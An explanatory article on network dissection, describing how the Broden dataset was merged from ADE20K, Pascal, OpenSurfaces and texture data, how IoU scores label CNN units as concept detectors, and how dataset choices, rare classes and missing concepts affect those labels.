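# The Broden Concept Dataset and IoU Scoring in Network Dissection

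## What Broden and the IoU score measure

Network dissection is a method for finding out which human concepts, if any, the individual components of an image-recognition network respond to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017). The method runs a large collection of labelled images through a trained network and attaches a word such as "lamp", "striped" or "red" to each component whose strongest responses fall on the parts of the images that carry that label. The images come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which the researchers built from several existing datasets. They scored how well a component's responses and a label coincide using intersection over union (IoU), a standard measure of overlap.

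### Units, activation maps and receptive fields

Network Dissection examines convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognition when the method appeared. These networks process an image in layers. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned numbers. The layer slides each filter across its input and, at every position, multiplies the filter's numbers by the input values beneath them and adds the products.

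CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of Stanford course notes, describes the first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012. The input image is 227 by 227 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels and moves 4 pixels at a time, so it has (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across and 55 down. This produces a 55-by-55 grid of numbers, called the filter's activation map for that image, with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern and low values elsewhere.

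AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, so it produces 96 activation maps per image. Engineers call each map a channel, and in network dissection a channel is a "unit". All positions in a map share the same filter, so a unit responds to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs in the image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for any function of the input that outputs a single number, including a weighted mixture of channels.

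Later layers take the maps of earlier layers as input, so their units can respond to more complicated patterns. Their maps are usually smaller. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, conv5, has 256 units, each with a map of 13 by 13 positions.

Each number in a map depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for the field's size, in which each layer adds its window width minus one, multiplied by the product of the step sizes of all earlier layers. In AlexNet, a first-layer value depends on an 11 by 11 pixel square. The next layer keeps the largest value in each window of 3 by 3 positions. Those positions lie 4 pixels apart, so the field grows to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide. By the pooling layer after conv5, it is 195 pixels wide, which is most of the width of the image.

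The region that affects a unit's response in practice is considerably smaller. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured it by making about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a small patch covering a different location, and recording where the patch changed the response. In a network with AlexNet's design trained to recognise scenes, the effective field at that same pooling layer averaged 72 pixels across. A high value in one cell of a late activation map therefore corresponds to a fairly specific part of the image, so it makes sense to ask what that part contains.

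### Labelled pixels and overlap

Many image datasets give each picture a single label, such as "bedroom", which doesn't help determine whether a unit responds to the lamp or to the bed beside it. Pixel-level labels record what each pixel shows. Dividing an image into labelled regions this way is called segmentation, and the set of pixels in an image that carry a given concept is that concept's label mask.

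Network dissection treats each unit as if it were a segmentation program. The pixels where the unit responds strongly form a second mask, the activation mask, and the method measures how well the two masks agree. Suppose an image is 4 by 4 pixels. The lamp occupies the four pixels marked L, and the unit responds strongly at the four pixels marked A.

```
label mask        activation mask

.  .  .  .        .  .  .  .
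.  L  L  .        .  .  A  A
.  L  L  .        .  .  A  A
.  .  .  .        .  .  .  .
```

Two pixels belong to both masks, and six belong to at least one. IoU is the first count divided by the second, which gives 2/6, or about 0.33. It is 1 when the masks are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. It is also low when one mask is much larger than the other. A unit that activated on all 16 pixels would cover the whole lamp but score only 4/16, or 0.25, and a unit that activated on a single pixel inside the lamp would score 1/4, also 0.25.

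Scores on real images are usually well below 1. The *Network Dissection* project web page, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, shows thirty units from three networks as examples of detectors for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293.

### From written descriptions to automatic scores

Before network dissection, researchers found out what a unit responded to by looking at the images that activated it. Zhou and colleagues did this systematically in 2014. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most, cut out the regions responsible, and showed them to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers wrote down the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups ranging from simple colours to whole scenes. A unit's precision was the share of images that fit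 its theme, and around 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. In the last pooling layer of the scene-trained network, the researchers found 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, although the network was trained without object labels.

The procedure was labour-intensive. Workers had to inspect 15,360 images for one layer of 256 units, and the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152, a much deeper network from 2015, has 2,048 units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) wrote that they replaced the workers partly because human evaluation does not scale to networks of that size. Results were also hard to compare because workers could use any words they liked. The 2014 researchers had to match the answers by hand to the object names in a labelled dataset before they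 could count them.

Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy case to show another weakness of looking only at a unit's top images. The case has six photographs, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active on the first three. "Pet" is the right description, but all three active images also show an animal, so a judge who sees only those images has no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal". The opposite check, the share of a concept's images that activate the unit, can't distinguish "pet" from the narrower "dog" and "cat", because all three get full marks. IoU penalises both kinds of error. It gives 3/3 for "pet", 2/3 for "dog", 1/3 for "cat" and 3/6 for "animal".

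Network dissection replaces the open-ended description with a fixed vocabulary and the worker with a calculation. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect images with labels for many concepts, down to the pixel where possible. Broden supplies 1,197 concepts in six categories: colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes.
2. Run every image through the network and record the activation map of every unit.
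3. For each unit, find the activation value that only its strongest responses exceed (the top 0.5% in the original method).
4. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label masks, and mark the pixels that reach this value. These pixels are the activation mask.
5. Compare the activation masks with the label masks of each concept, and compute one IoU per concept over the whole set of relevant images.
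6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a concept detector if that IoU exceeds a cutoff (0.04 in the original method).

These steps require no further training. Linear probes do, because they are small classifiers that a researcher trains on a layer's activations to see what information the layer contains. A probe can detect a concept by combining hundreds of weighted units, whereas network dissection evaluates each unit individually.

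### Interpretability as alignment

Network Dissection examines units one at a time because Bau and colleagues defined interpretability as alignment between single units and single concepts that people recognise. This definition draws on the idea of a disentangled representation, in which each variable stands for one meaningful factor of the problem. In the extreme case, every unit would match exactly one concept. Bau and colleagues did not expect this of real layers, and they noted earlier evidence that a concept often corresponds to several units in combination. They wanted to know how close a layer comes to the extreme case.

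Alignment in this sense is different from how useful the layer is for classification. Suppose a layer has two units, the first with the value 1 on lamps and the second with the value 1 on beds, and both 0 otherwise. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes each new unit a mixture of the old ones. A lamp now produces the values 0.71 and 0.71, and a bed produces −0.71 and 0.71. The second new unit responds equally to lamps and beds, so neither word describes it. The rotation loses no information, though. For example, the next layer can recover the old lamp unit by adding the two new values and multiplying by 0.71.

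Bau and colleagues applied the same operation, a random rotation, to the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on scenes. The number of unique detectors, their term for the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one unit, fell by 80%. Smaller rotations produced smaller losses. These results conflict with the default view at the time, which they took from a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. On that view, a random rotation should leave the number of interpretable units about the same.

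The rotated layer could still support the same classifications, because the layers above it can undo the rotation. Zhou and colleagues confirmed in the journal version that a network can learn to do this. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that classified 50.3% of scenes correctly and retrained the top layers from scratch, once on the original representation and once on a rotated one. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original representation and 51.7% with the rotated one.

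A network's accuracy and its number of detectors are related, but one can rise while the other falls. In the 2017 experiments, batch normalization, an ordinary training technique that rescales activations, raised an AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but markedly reduced its number of detectors. Bau and colleagues also used the last convolutional layers of several networks as features for a new task, recognising human actions in photographs, and the layers with more object detectors tended to do better. However, the best performer was a ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had fewer object detectors than the same design trained on scenes. Neither the number of detectors nor accuracy is therefore a good substitute for the other.

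### Reading a count of detectors

Network dissection results are usually reported as counts of concept detectors. If a researcher reports that a layer has 64 concept detectors, this could mean 64 units or 64 distinct concepts, since several units often match the same concept. Either count also depends on factors other than the layer.

The researchers who developed the method later changed it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another scene classifier. It counted the top 1% of activations as strong responses, took its masks from a segmentation program instead of Broden's labels, and had 1,825 concepts to choose from. It found units matching 93 of them: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The kinds of concept it lists do not include textures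 or scenes, so a unit that responded to stripes would have had to match something else or go uncounted. Smaller changes also affect the results. The developers of CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the original code, warn that its results differ slightly because it enlarges the activation maps with a different function.

Comparisons between representations can hold up even if the individual detector counts are somewhat arbitrary. The rotation experiment kept the dataset and both cutoffs fixed and changed only the representation, so the 80% loss must come from the representation. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the IoU cutoff changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. If a layer has 64 concept detectors, however, that count alone doesn't show how much is due to the network and how much to the dataset and cutoffs.

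## How Broden was merged from five labelled datasets

Network dissection can label a unit "lamp" only if it has images in which someone has marked the lamps. Bau and colleagues wanted to test units against simple concepts such as colours as well as complex ones such as objects and scenes, so they merged five existing datasets, each with its own kinds of label, and added colour labels computed automatically from the images. They had to decide which words mean the same thing and how many images a word needs to be included, and these decisions determine which labels a unit can receive.

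### The five sources

ADE20K, a collection of photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, contributes the most kinds of label. Each photograph has one scene name, such as "bedroom". Annotators marked the pixels of each object and, for some objects, of their parts. Bolei Zhou and Antonio Torralba, two of the developers of network dissection, also worked on ADE20K.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released the code that builds Broden. For each ADE20K photograph, the code reads the object labels from a second image file, whose colour values encode class numbers. It divides a pixel's red value by 10, drops the remainder, multiplies the result by 256 and adds the green value, so a pixel with red 20 and green 37 has class number 2 × 256 + 37 = 549. The blue value distinguishes separate examples of the same class, such as two chairs, but the code ignores it, so the label mask for "chair" covers every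 chair in the image. Parts have their own files, one for each level of detail. For example, a house might have a door at the first level and the door's handle at the second.

Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part both label photographs from PASCAL VOC 2010, a collection assembled for an annual object-recognition competition. Pascal-Context supplies objects and Pascal-Part supplies parts, such as the legs of a cat. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba credit Pascal-Context to Roozbeh Mottaghi and colleagues and Pascal-Part to Xianjie Chen and colleagues, both in 2014. The script that builds Broden downloads the photographs once and then downloads the two sets of labels, so Broden's five sources of labels cover four collections of photographs.

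OpenSurfaces supplies material labels, such as fabric and paper. The code can also read the scene names and object labels that come with its photographs, but a setting restricts OpenSurfaces to chosen kinds of label, and the published table of Broden's contents lists it as a source of materials only. Some OpenSurfaces photographs have no labels. A comment in the code recommends leaving these out, but the lines there that would do so are disabled.

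The Describable Textures Dataset, by Mircea Cimpoi and colleagues, supplies the texture labels. These are adjectives such as "striped" and "chequered", and each one applies to a whole image. The code computes the colour labels for every photograph, so they have no source dataset.

| Photographs | Labels in Broden |
|---|---|
| ADE20K | scenes, objects, parts, colours |
| PASCAL VOC 2010 | objects (from Pascal-Context), parts (from Pascal-Part), colours |
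| OpenSurfaces | materials, colours |
| Describable Textures Dataset | textures, colours |

Despite the words "Densely Labeled" in Broden's full name, not every image has labels of every kind. Colour is the only category that all four collections share. An OpenSurfaces photograph may show a lamp, but if only its material labels entered Broden, none of its pixels are labelled "lamp". The scoring formula therefore leaves out images that have no label in the category under test.

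### Classes and images

Bau and colleagues give the number of classes in each category and the average number of images per class. Zhou and colleagues repeat these figures in the journal version. The last column below multiplies the two numbers to estimate how many image labels each category has. An image that shows a bed and a lamp adds two labels to the object total, one for each class.

| Category | Classes | Average images per class | Image labels in total (approximate) |
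|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | 17,800 |
| Object | 584 | 491 | 287,000 |
| Part | 234 | 854 | 200,000 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | 54,500 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | 6,600 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | 652,000 |

Broden has at least 59,250 images, which is the average number of images per colour in the table. An image counts at most once towards each colour, so the average colour cannot appear in more images than Broden has. The table does not give the total, but it is probably somewhat higher, because some images must lack colours such as pink or purple.

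The categories cover the dataset unevenly. Each ADE20K photograph has one scene name, so about 17,800 images have a scene label, which is at most 30% of the total. At most 6,600 images, or about 11%, have a texture label, and the number is probably lower because one image can have several textures.

The average colour appears in about 1,560 times as many images as the average scene. Bau and colleagues kept only labels with at least 10 image samples, and the average scene has just 38. Scores for rare classes therefore depend on very few images. If a scene has 10 images and a unit happens to respond strongly to something unusual in one of them, that image supplies a tenth of the label mask, whereas a single image makes almost no difference to the score for a colour.

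### Joining words that mean the same thing

Datasets often use different names for the same thing. PASCAL VOC, for example, uses "aeroplane" where Broden uses "airplane". Bau and colleagues merged labels that share a synonym, so that every class corresponds to an English word. The word lists in the code also include phrases such as "chest of drawers".

Suppose the images contain 1,000 pixels labelled "airplane" and another 1,000 labelled "aeroplane", and a unit is active on half of each and nowhere else. If the labels stayed separate, the unit's mask and the "airplane" mask would overlap on 500 pixels and together cover 1,500, giving an IoU of 500/1,500, or 0.33. The IoU for "aeroplane" would be the same. After merging, the unit overlaps 1,000 of the label's 2,000 pixels, so its IoU is 0.5. The separate scores are lower because the unit's correct responses to one label count as errors against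 the other.

Merging the wrong labels lowers the IoU of a unit that detects only one of them. For example, a unit that is active on half of 1,000 toilet pixels and nowhere else has an IoU of 0.5 with "toilet". If the class also included 1,000 pixels of tin cans, the IoU would fall to 500/2,000, or 0.25.

Merging the datasets could easily have grouped unrelated concepts, because many source labels include synonyms. ADE20K separates them with commas and OpenSurfaces with slashes. "Can" is slang for a toilet, and "wheel" is an old word for a bicycle, so a program that joined every pair of labels with a word in common could put toilets with tin cans, or bicycles with steering wheels.

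Bau and colleagues used a blacklist of 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car". In the code, the list also excludes "throne" and "can" as synonyms for "toilet", "pot" for "flowerpot", and "wheel" for both "bicycle" and "steering wheel". The released list has 41 entries. Thirteen only remove "left", "right" or "person" from the names of body parts, and the other 28 contain 30 pairs of a name and an excluded synonym. The pair "head" and "caput" has no effect because "head" appears twice in the list and Python keeps only the second entry, which leaves 29 pairs.

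A second list, with about 70 entries, gives preferred names. It replaces "kerb" with "curb", "lift" with "elevator" and "television receiver" with "television". A short function in the code applies both lists to the names of a label, in these steps:

1. If none of the names is in either list, leave the label unchanged.
2. Look up the preferred names and put them in front of the original names.
3. Look up every name now present in the blacklist, and delete the words that should not stand for it.
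4. Delete duplicates.

Suppose a label has the names "toilet, can, throne". The second step adds nothing, and the third deletes "can" and "throne", which leaves "toilet". For a label named "left arm", the second step produces "arm, left arm". The entry for "arm" lists "left arm" as a name to avoid, so the third step leaves only "arm".

Broden also ignores positional words such as "left" and "top". The lists in the code remove "left" and "right" from arms, feet, hands, legs and shoulders, and "person" from names such as "person torso". They are mainly for cleaning up the ADE20K names. They have no entry for "top" or for a compound such as "left front cat leg", so a different part of the code must simplify those names.

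The developer who wrote these lists explained in a comment that they had selected pairs by hand, keeping those that seemed "unambiguously the same" in ordinary use. Another comment, beside an entry for a scene, reads "why is this word airport-airport?" The lists also contain at least one typo. The developer meant to replace ADE20K's "windowpane" with "window" but typed "windopane", so the rule does not apply to the correctly spelled word. Such a typo would not change the pixels in a label mask, but it could change the name a unit receives.

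### Several labels on one pixel

Broden allows a pixel to belong to several classes at once. Bau and colleagues give the example of a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg". In Broden, this pixel has the labels "cat", "leg" and the colour "black". Broden uses the same "cat" and "leg" labels across all the source datasets, and it drops the words "left" and "front".

Broden has no class for cat legs. If a unit responds only to the legs of cats, the closest classes are "cat" and "leg", which are both too broad. Suppose the images contain 10,000 cat pixels, of which 1,500 are on legs, and 20,000 leg pixels in total. A unit that is active on exactly the 1,500 cat-leg pixels would have an IoU of 1,500/10,000, or 0.15, with "cat" and 1,500/20,000, or 0.075, with "leg". Both scores are above the cutoff of 0.04, so the method would give the unit the higher-scoring label, "cat", even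 though the unit responds only to cats' legs.

The categories also differ in how the code stores their labels. Objects, materials and colours each have one grid of numbers per image, with one class at each position. Parts in ADE20K can have several grids, one for each level of detail, so a pixel on a door handle can be labelled both "door" and "handle". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, with a single number for the scene and a list of numbers for the texture.

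A scene or texture label applies to every pixel in the image. In a photograph labelled "bedroom", the pixels of the lamp, the window and the carpet all count as "bedroom". A unit that is active on only a tenth of each bedroom photograph can therefore have an IoU of at most 0.1 for "bedroom", even if it is active in no other images.

Texture images can have more than one label because the Describable Textures Dataset provides a file of joint annotations, in which each line gives an image and all the textures that apply to it. If a line lists both "striped" and "lined", the whole image belongs to the label masks of both textures, so a unit that responds to it gains the same overlap with each. Only images with just one of the two labels can help to separate the textures.

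### Naming the colours

A program assigns Broden's colour labels from eleven common English names: black, blue, brown, grey, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white and yellow. It relies on work by Joost van de Weijer and colleagues, who used pictures from Google Images to estimate the probability that people would call each possible colour by each of these names.

Digital images store a colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. There are about 16.8 million combinations, so the program groups similar colours into bins. It divides each number by 8 and drops the remainder, which leaves a number from 0 to 31. This gives 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 bins of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 colours each.

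For example, a pixel with red 200, green 30 and blue 40 goes into bin (25, 3, 5), along with all colours with red from 200 to 207, green from 24 to 31 and blue from 40 to 47. The program then looks up the bin in a stored table, which holds only the most probable colour name for each bin. If a bin had a probability of 0.45 for "brown", 0.40 for "red" and 0.15 for "orange", every pixel in it would be labelled "brown" and none would count towards "red".

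As a result, the names cover wide ranges of colour. The developers also recorded an average colour for each name, weighted by the probabilities. The average for "red" is (155, 84, 77), a dull brick colour, while pure red is (255, 0, 0). The averages for "orange" (182, 106, 65) and "brown" (140, 116, 88) are fairly close to it. A unit that responds to bright red traffic signs would therefore be scored against a "red" label that also includes many brick walls.

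The program labels each pixel separately and does not correct for lighting, so a white wall in shadow can be labelled "grey". Black-and-white photographs also receive colour labels, because the program copies their single brightness value into all three colour channels. Since the three values are always equal, these pixels can fall into only 32 of the 32,768 bins.

The code can ignore colours that cover only a small share of an image, but the parts that read ADE20K, OpenSurfaces and the textures leave this option off, so a single pink pixel is enough to give an image a pink label. This probably helps explain why the eleven colours each appear in at least 59,250 images on average, even though few photographs have large areas of all eleven.

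### Why 1,376 entries make 1,197 classes

The class counts in the six categories add up to 468 + 584 + 234 + 32 + 47 + 11 = 1,376, but Zhou and colleagues give a total of 1,197 classes, and Bau and colleagues describe the method as 1,197 segmentation tasks. Neither paper's description of Broden explains the difference of 179.

The code suggests that some words belong to more than one category. For example, a door can be an object in one photograph and a part of a house in another. If Broden has one "door" class but the table counts it under both objects and parts, the table's total will be larger than the number of classes.

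A label can belong to more than one category, but the scoring code needs a single category for each label. It therefore assigns a primary category, the one in which the label has the highest coverage, meaning the total image area it occupies. If doors covered an area equal to 300 full images as objects and 50 as parts, the primary category of "door" would be object.

Scenes and colours cannot share a class with any other category, because the code adds "-s" to scene names and "-c" to colour names. This keeps the colour "orange" separate from the fruit, for example. The other four categories have 584 + 234 + 32 + 47 = 897 entries. If overlap accounts for the whole difference of 179, they contain 897 − 179 = 718 distinct classes. Objects and parts alone have 818 entries, so at least 100 words would have to name both an object and a part.

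This explanation is plausible, but the code alone does not confirm it. Counting the labels that appear in more than one category in Broden's label files would settle the question.

Bau and colleagues' scoring code allows a label to be the best match only within its primary category. If "door" is primarily an object, a unit that responds to doors always counts as an object detector, even if it mainly responds to car doors. The number of part detectors in a layer therefore depends partly on how much area each word covers as an object elsewhere in Broden. The primary category also determines which images enter the label's score.

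### Image sizes and label masks

Broden comes in three versions, with images of 224 by 224, 227 by 227 and 384 by 384 pixels. Networks usually take images of a fixed size, and the code's instructions recommend the 227-pixel version for AlexNet and the 224-pixel version for VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet. A download is about 1 GB.

Researchers can also rebuild Broden from the original datasets with a script. The script downloads the July 2016 release of ADE20K, the PASCAL VOC 2010 training and validation photographs, version 1.0.1 of the Describable Textures Dataset and the first release of OpenSurfaces. It then merges them once for each image size. Using a later version of ADE20K with new or corrected labels could produce different classes and masks.

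The label masks have a lower resolution than the images. Comments in the code describe masks of 192 by 192 positions, half the width and height of the 384-pixel images, so each position covers 2 by 2 image pixels. The same ratio would give 112 by 112 positions for the 224-pixel images, or 12,544 positions for 50,176 pixels, and about 113 by 113 for the 227-pixel images.

A program can shrink a photograph by averaging the colours of neighbouring pixels, but this doesn't work for a grid of labels because class numbers are only codes. If class 10 is "bed" and class 20 is "lamp", an average of 15 would refer to something unrelated. A separate ADE20K module in the same code avoids this by copying the nearest label, but a thin object such as a wire can then lose some of its pixels or disappear from the mask.

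The pixels in Broden's IoU scores are therefore positions in these smaller masks. This has little effect on large objects, which still cover hundreds or thousands of positions. But a 10×10-pixel object in the image covers only about 25 positions in the mask, so an error of one position along one side changes its area by 20%.

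## Which concepts the dataset can and cannot supply

Network dissection labels units only with classes from its probing dataset, the labelled images it runs through the network. Bau and colleagues warned in 2017 that a unit matching a concept outside Broden's 1,197 classes will not score well, even if people would easily recognise the concept. A low score can therefore mean the unit matches no human concept, or that it matches one missing from Broden.

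### Concepts without a class of their own

Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept Broden lacks. If a unit responds to corners, the method can compare it only with labeled classes such as "wall", "ceiling" and "floor". Suppose the unit is active on 10,000 pixels around corners, of which 4,000 are wall, and the images contain 1,000,000 wall pixels. Its IoU with "wall" is 4,000/1,006,000, or about 0.004, a tenth of the cutoff. Its scores for "ceiling" and "floor" would be similarly low, so the method would not count the unit as a concept detector.

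A missing concept can also lead to a misleading label. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) examined a scene classifier using the labels in ADE20K. One unit seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which ADE20K has no classes for. The best match was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. This label is understandable, since shop fronts often carry a name, but it misrepresents the unit. La Rosa and Gilpin split each unit's activations into five ranges and allow combinations of up to three labels, so their scores are not directly comparable with the original cutoff of 0.04. Bau and colleagues show a similar case, in which people described an AlexNet unit as responding to horizontal lines and the method labelled it "crosswalk".

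Other concepts, such as cat legs, are narrower than any class. Zhou and colleagues mention a unit that responds only to the leg of a wooden stool, which would have a low IoU with "chair". Its IoU could be no higher than the share of chair pixels that belong to such legs. If that share were 2%, the method would ignore the unit despite its perfect selectivity, but at 5% it would count the unit as a chair detector.

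Units can also be broader than the classes. Zhou and colleagues show one in GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs. Suppose such a unit covers all 60,000 dog pixels and all 40,000 horse pixels in a dataset and nothing else. Its IoU is 0.6 with "dog" and 0.4 with "horse", so it is labeled "dog", and the label omits its response to horses.

### Rare scenes and common colours

Even when Broden includes the right class, it may have few images of it, especially if the class is a scene. Scene classes average 38 images each, so a different set of photographs could noticeably change the score.

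As a rough estimate, if a unit has an IoU of 0.05 with some concept, and the overlap between the two masks has a standard deviation across images of 1.5 times its mean, then the relative uncertainty in the average overlap is 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of images. The union is more stable because it also includes the pixels that only one mask covers, so the IoU has roughly the same relative uncertainty as the overlap.

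| Images of the concept | Relative uncertainty | Likely range for an IoU of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the minimum in Broden) | 47% | 0.026 to 0.074 |
| 38 (average scene) | 24% | 0.038 to 0.062 |
| 491 (average object) | 7% | 0.047 to 0.053 |
| 59,250 (average colour) | 0.6% | 0.0497 to 0.0503 |

The ranges extend one standard error either way, which covers about two thirds of possible samples. For an average scene, the range includes the cutoff of 0.04, so whether the unit counts as a detector depends partly on which photographs the dataset happened to include. The figure of 1.5 is an assumption, and a smaller figure would narrow all the ranges in proportion.

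Choosing the highest of many scores makes the problem worse, because it favours scores that chance has pushed up. If each of the 468 scenes had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the cutoff by accident, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.999^468, or 37%. The real chance for each scene is unknown. Bau and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues chose each label and calculated its IoU from the same images, and they did not estimate the uncertainty of individual scores. One way to check a label would be to recalculate its score on images not used to choose it.

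### One network, two probing datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much unit labels depend on the probing dataset. They took a ResNet18 network trained on Places365 to classify photographs into 365 kinds of scene and labelled its units twice, once with Broden's 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with Broden's 10,103 images from Pascal. The table shows the labels and IoU scores of six units.

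| Unit | Label with ADE20K | Label with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | car (0.218) | car (0.156) |
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 318 | computer (0.079) | television (0.251) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | television (0.086) |

The researchers compared 123 units that passed the 0.04 cutoff with both datasets. The labels were very different for 60 of them according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its appendix. So about half of the labels (49% to 56%) changed substantially with the images.

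The datasets contain different things in different proportions. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of those from ADE20K. Photographs of the same class also differ, since Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. The activation value that marks a unit's top 0.5% of responses also changes with the dataset. If a dataset has few horses, the top 0.5% for a unit that responds to horses must include other things, such as pool tables. The unit could then get different labels from different datasets, and each label could accurately describe its strongest responses to the images in that dataset.

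Some units respond to several unrelated things, which could explain the changes. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue against this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both of their labels. However, a low score for the second concept might only mean that it is rare in that dataset. Suppose a unit is active on 100,000 pixels of the ADE20K images, which contain 2,000 horse pixels. Its IoU with "horse" could not exceed 0.02 even if it were active on every horse pixel. The check therefore doesn't rule out units that respond to both pool tables and horses.

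The choice of probing dataset also affects methods that don't use IoU. For 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers on each dataset to find the direction in a layer's activations that best separates images with the concept from images without it. They compared the two datasets' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was below 0.1, although each direction recognised its concept fairly well. They recommend choosing a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. They tested network dissection on only one network, so the share of labels that change with the dataset could be different for other networks.

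### Does Broden favour networks trained on scenes?

Broden takes all its scene labels, and many of its object and part labels, from ADE20K's photographs of scenes. This could affect one of the main results of network dissection. Bau and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues found more unique detectors in networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, than in the same architectures trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs of single objects. They suggest this is because scenes contain several objects, so a network that classifies scenes benefits from having object detectors.

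The labels may also account for part of the difference. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than 100 breeds of dog, so a network trained on it might have ten units for ten different breeds. In Broden, all ten would have to match "dog", so together they would add one unique detector. A scene network with ten units for ten kinds of furniture could add ten, because ADE20K labels furniture in detail.

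Some indirect evidence supports this idea. To measure how closely each probing dataset resembles Places365, Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the last layer of their scene classifier and retrained it to reproduce the original network's predictions on the probing images. It matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20K is the closer of the two. Zhou and colleagues found that features from networks trained on Places work better than features from ImageNet networks for classifying other scene datasets, but worse for classifying a dataset of objects.

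Neither finding measures the effect on the number of detectors, so the idea that Broden favors scene networks remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by dissecting both kinds of network with photographs of single objects and detailed labels, and checking whether the gap shrinks. This possible bias matters less in comparisons between networks trained on the same data, such as an AlexNet and a ResNet both trained on Places.

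### Cleaning or narrowing the vocabulary

The simplest way to deal with rare classes is to remove them. *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) produced a cleaned version of Broden called Broden+, with 57,095 images. Broden+ includes an object class only if it appears in at least 50 images and covers at least 50,000 pixels. Parts must appear in at least 20 images and materials in at least 50. The researchers also merged similar materials by hand, such as stone with concrete, and converted ADE20K's scene names to the 365 classes of Places365.

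| Category | Classes in Broden | Classes in Broden+ |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 365 |
| Object | 584 | 335 |
| Part | 234 | 152 |
| Material | 32 | 26 |
| Texture | 47 | 47 |
| Colour | 11 | none |

The remaining object scores should be more reliable. In the calculation above, the relative uncertainty falls from 47% with 10 images to 21% with 50. But Broden+ drops 249 object classes, or 43%. A unit that responds to one of the dropped objects must now match another class or go uncounted, and a unit that responds only to concrete is scored against a class that also includes stone. The new scene names are also exactly the classes that Places365 networks learn, which could increase any advantage those networks have. Xiao and colleagues designed Broden+ for training segmentation networks, so they had no reason to keep rare or unusual concepts for labelling units.

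Researchers can also use ADE20K alone. La Rosa and Gilpin chose its validation images for one of their main experiments because earlier work on combinations of labels had often used them. ADE20K's annotators labelled whole images, whereas OpenSurfaces leaves some regions without a material. If an image has other material labels but nobody labelled its wooden table, a unit's correct response to the table counts as an error. Using only ADE20K avoids these gaps but loses the texture images, the OpenSurfaces materials and most of the dogs.

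ADE20K is a poor choice for labeling networks trained on other kinds of images. La Rosa and Gilpin used it to label a network that classifies bird species. The labels included "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (IoU 0.22), which have nothing to do with the network's task. These scores are higher than those of many sensible labels, so a high IoU does not by itself show that the probing dataset suits the network.

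### Masks from a segmentation model

A segmentation model, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, can label any number of images, unlike human annotators. Bau and colleagues used one in their 2020 study of VGG-16 so they could score units on held-out validation images.

The change also made it possible to study networks that generate images, whose output has no human labels. *GAN Dissection* (2018) examined such networks with Xiao and colleagues' segmentation model, which recognised 336 object classes, 29 parts and 25 materials. To find units that specialise in parts of objects, the researchers drew a box around each segmented object and divided the box into top, bottom, left and right halves. This added four classes for each object class, or 1,344 in total, without new annotation. "Bottom half of a chair" is closer to a stool's leg than "chair" is, although half a box often cuts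 across the real parts of an object.

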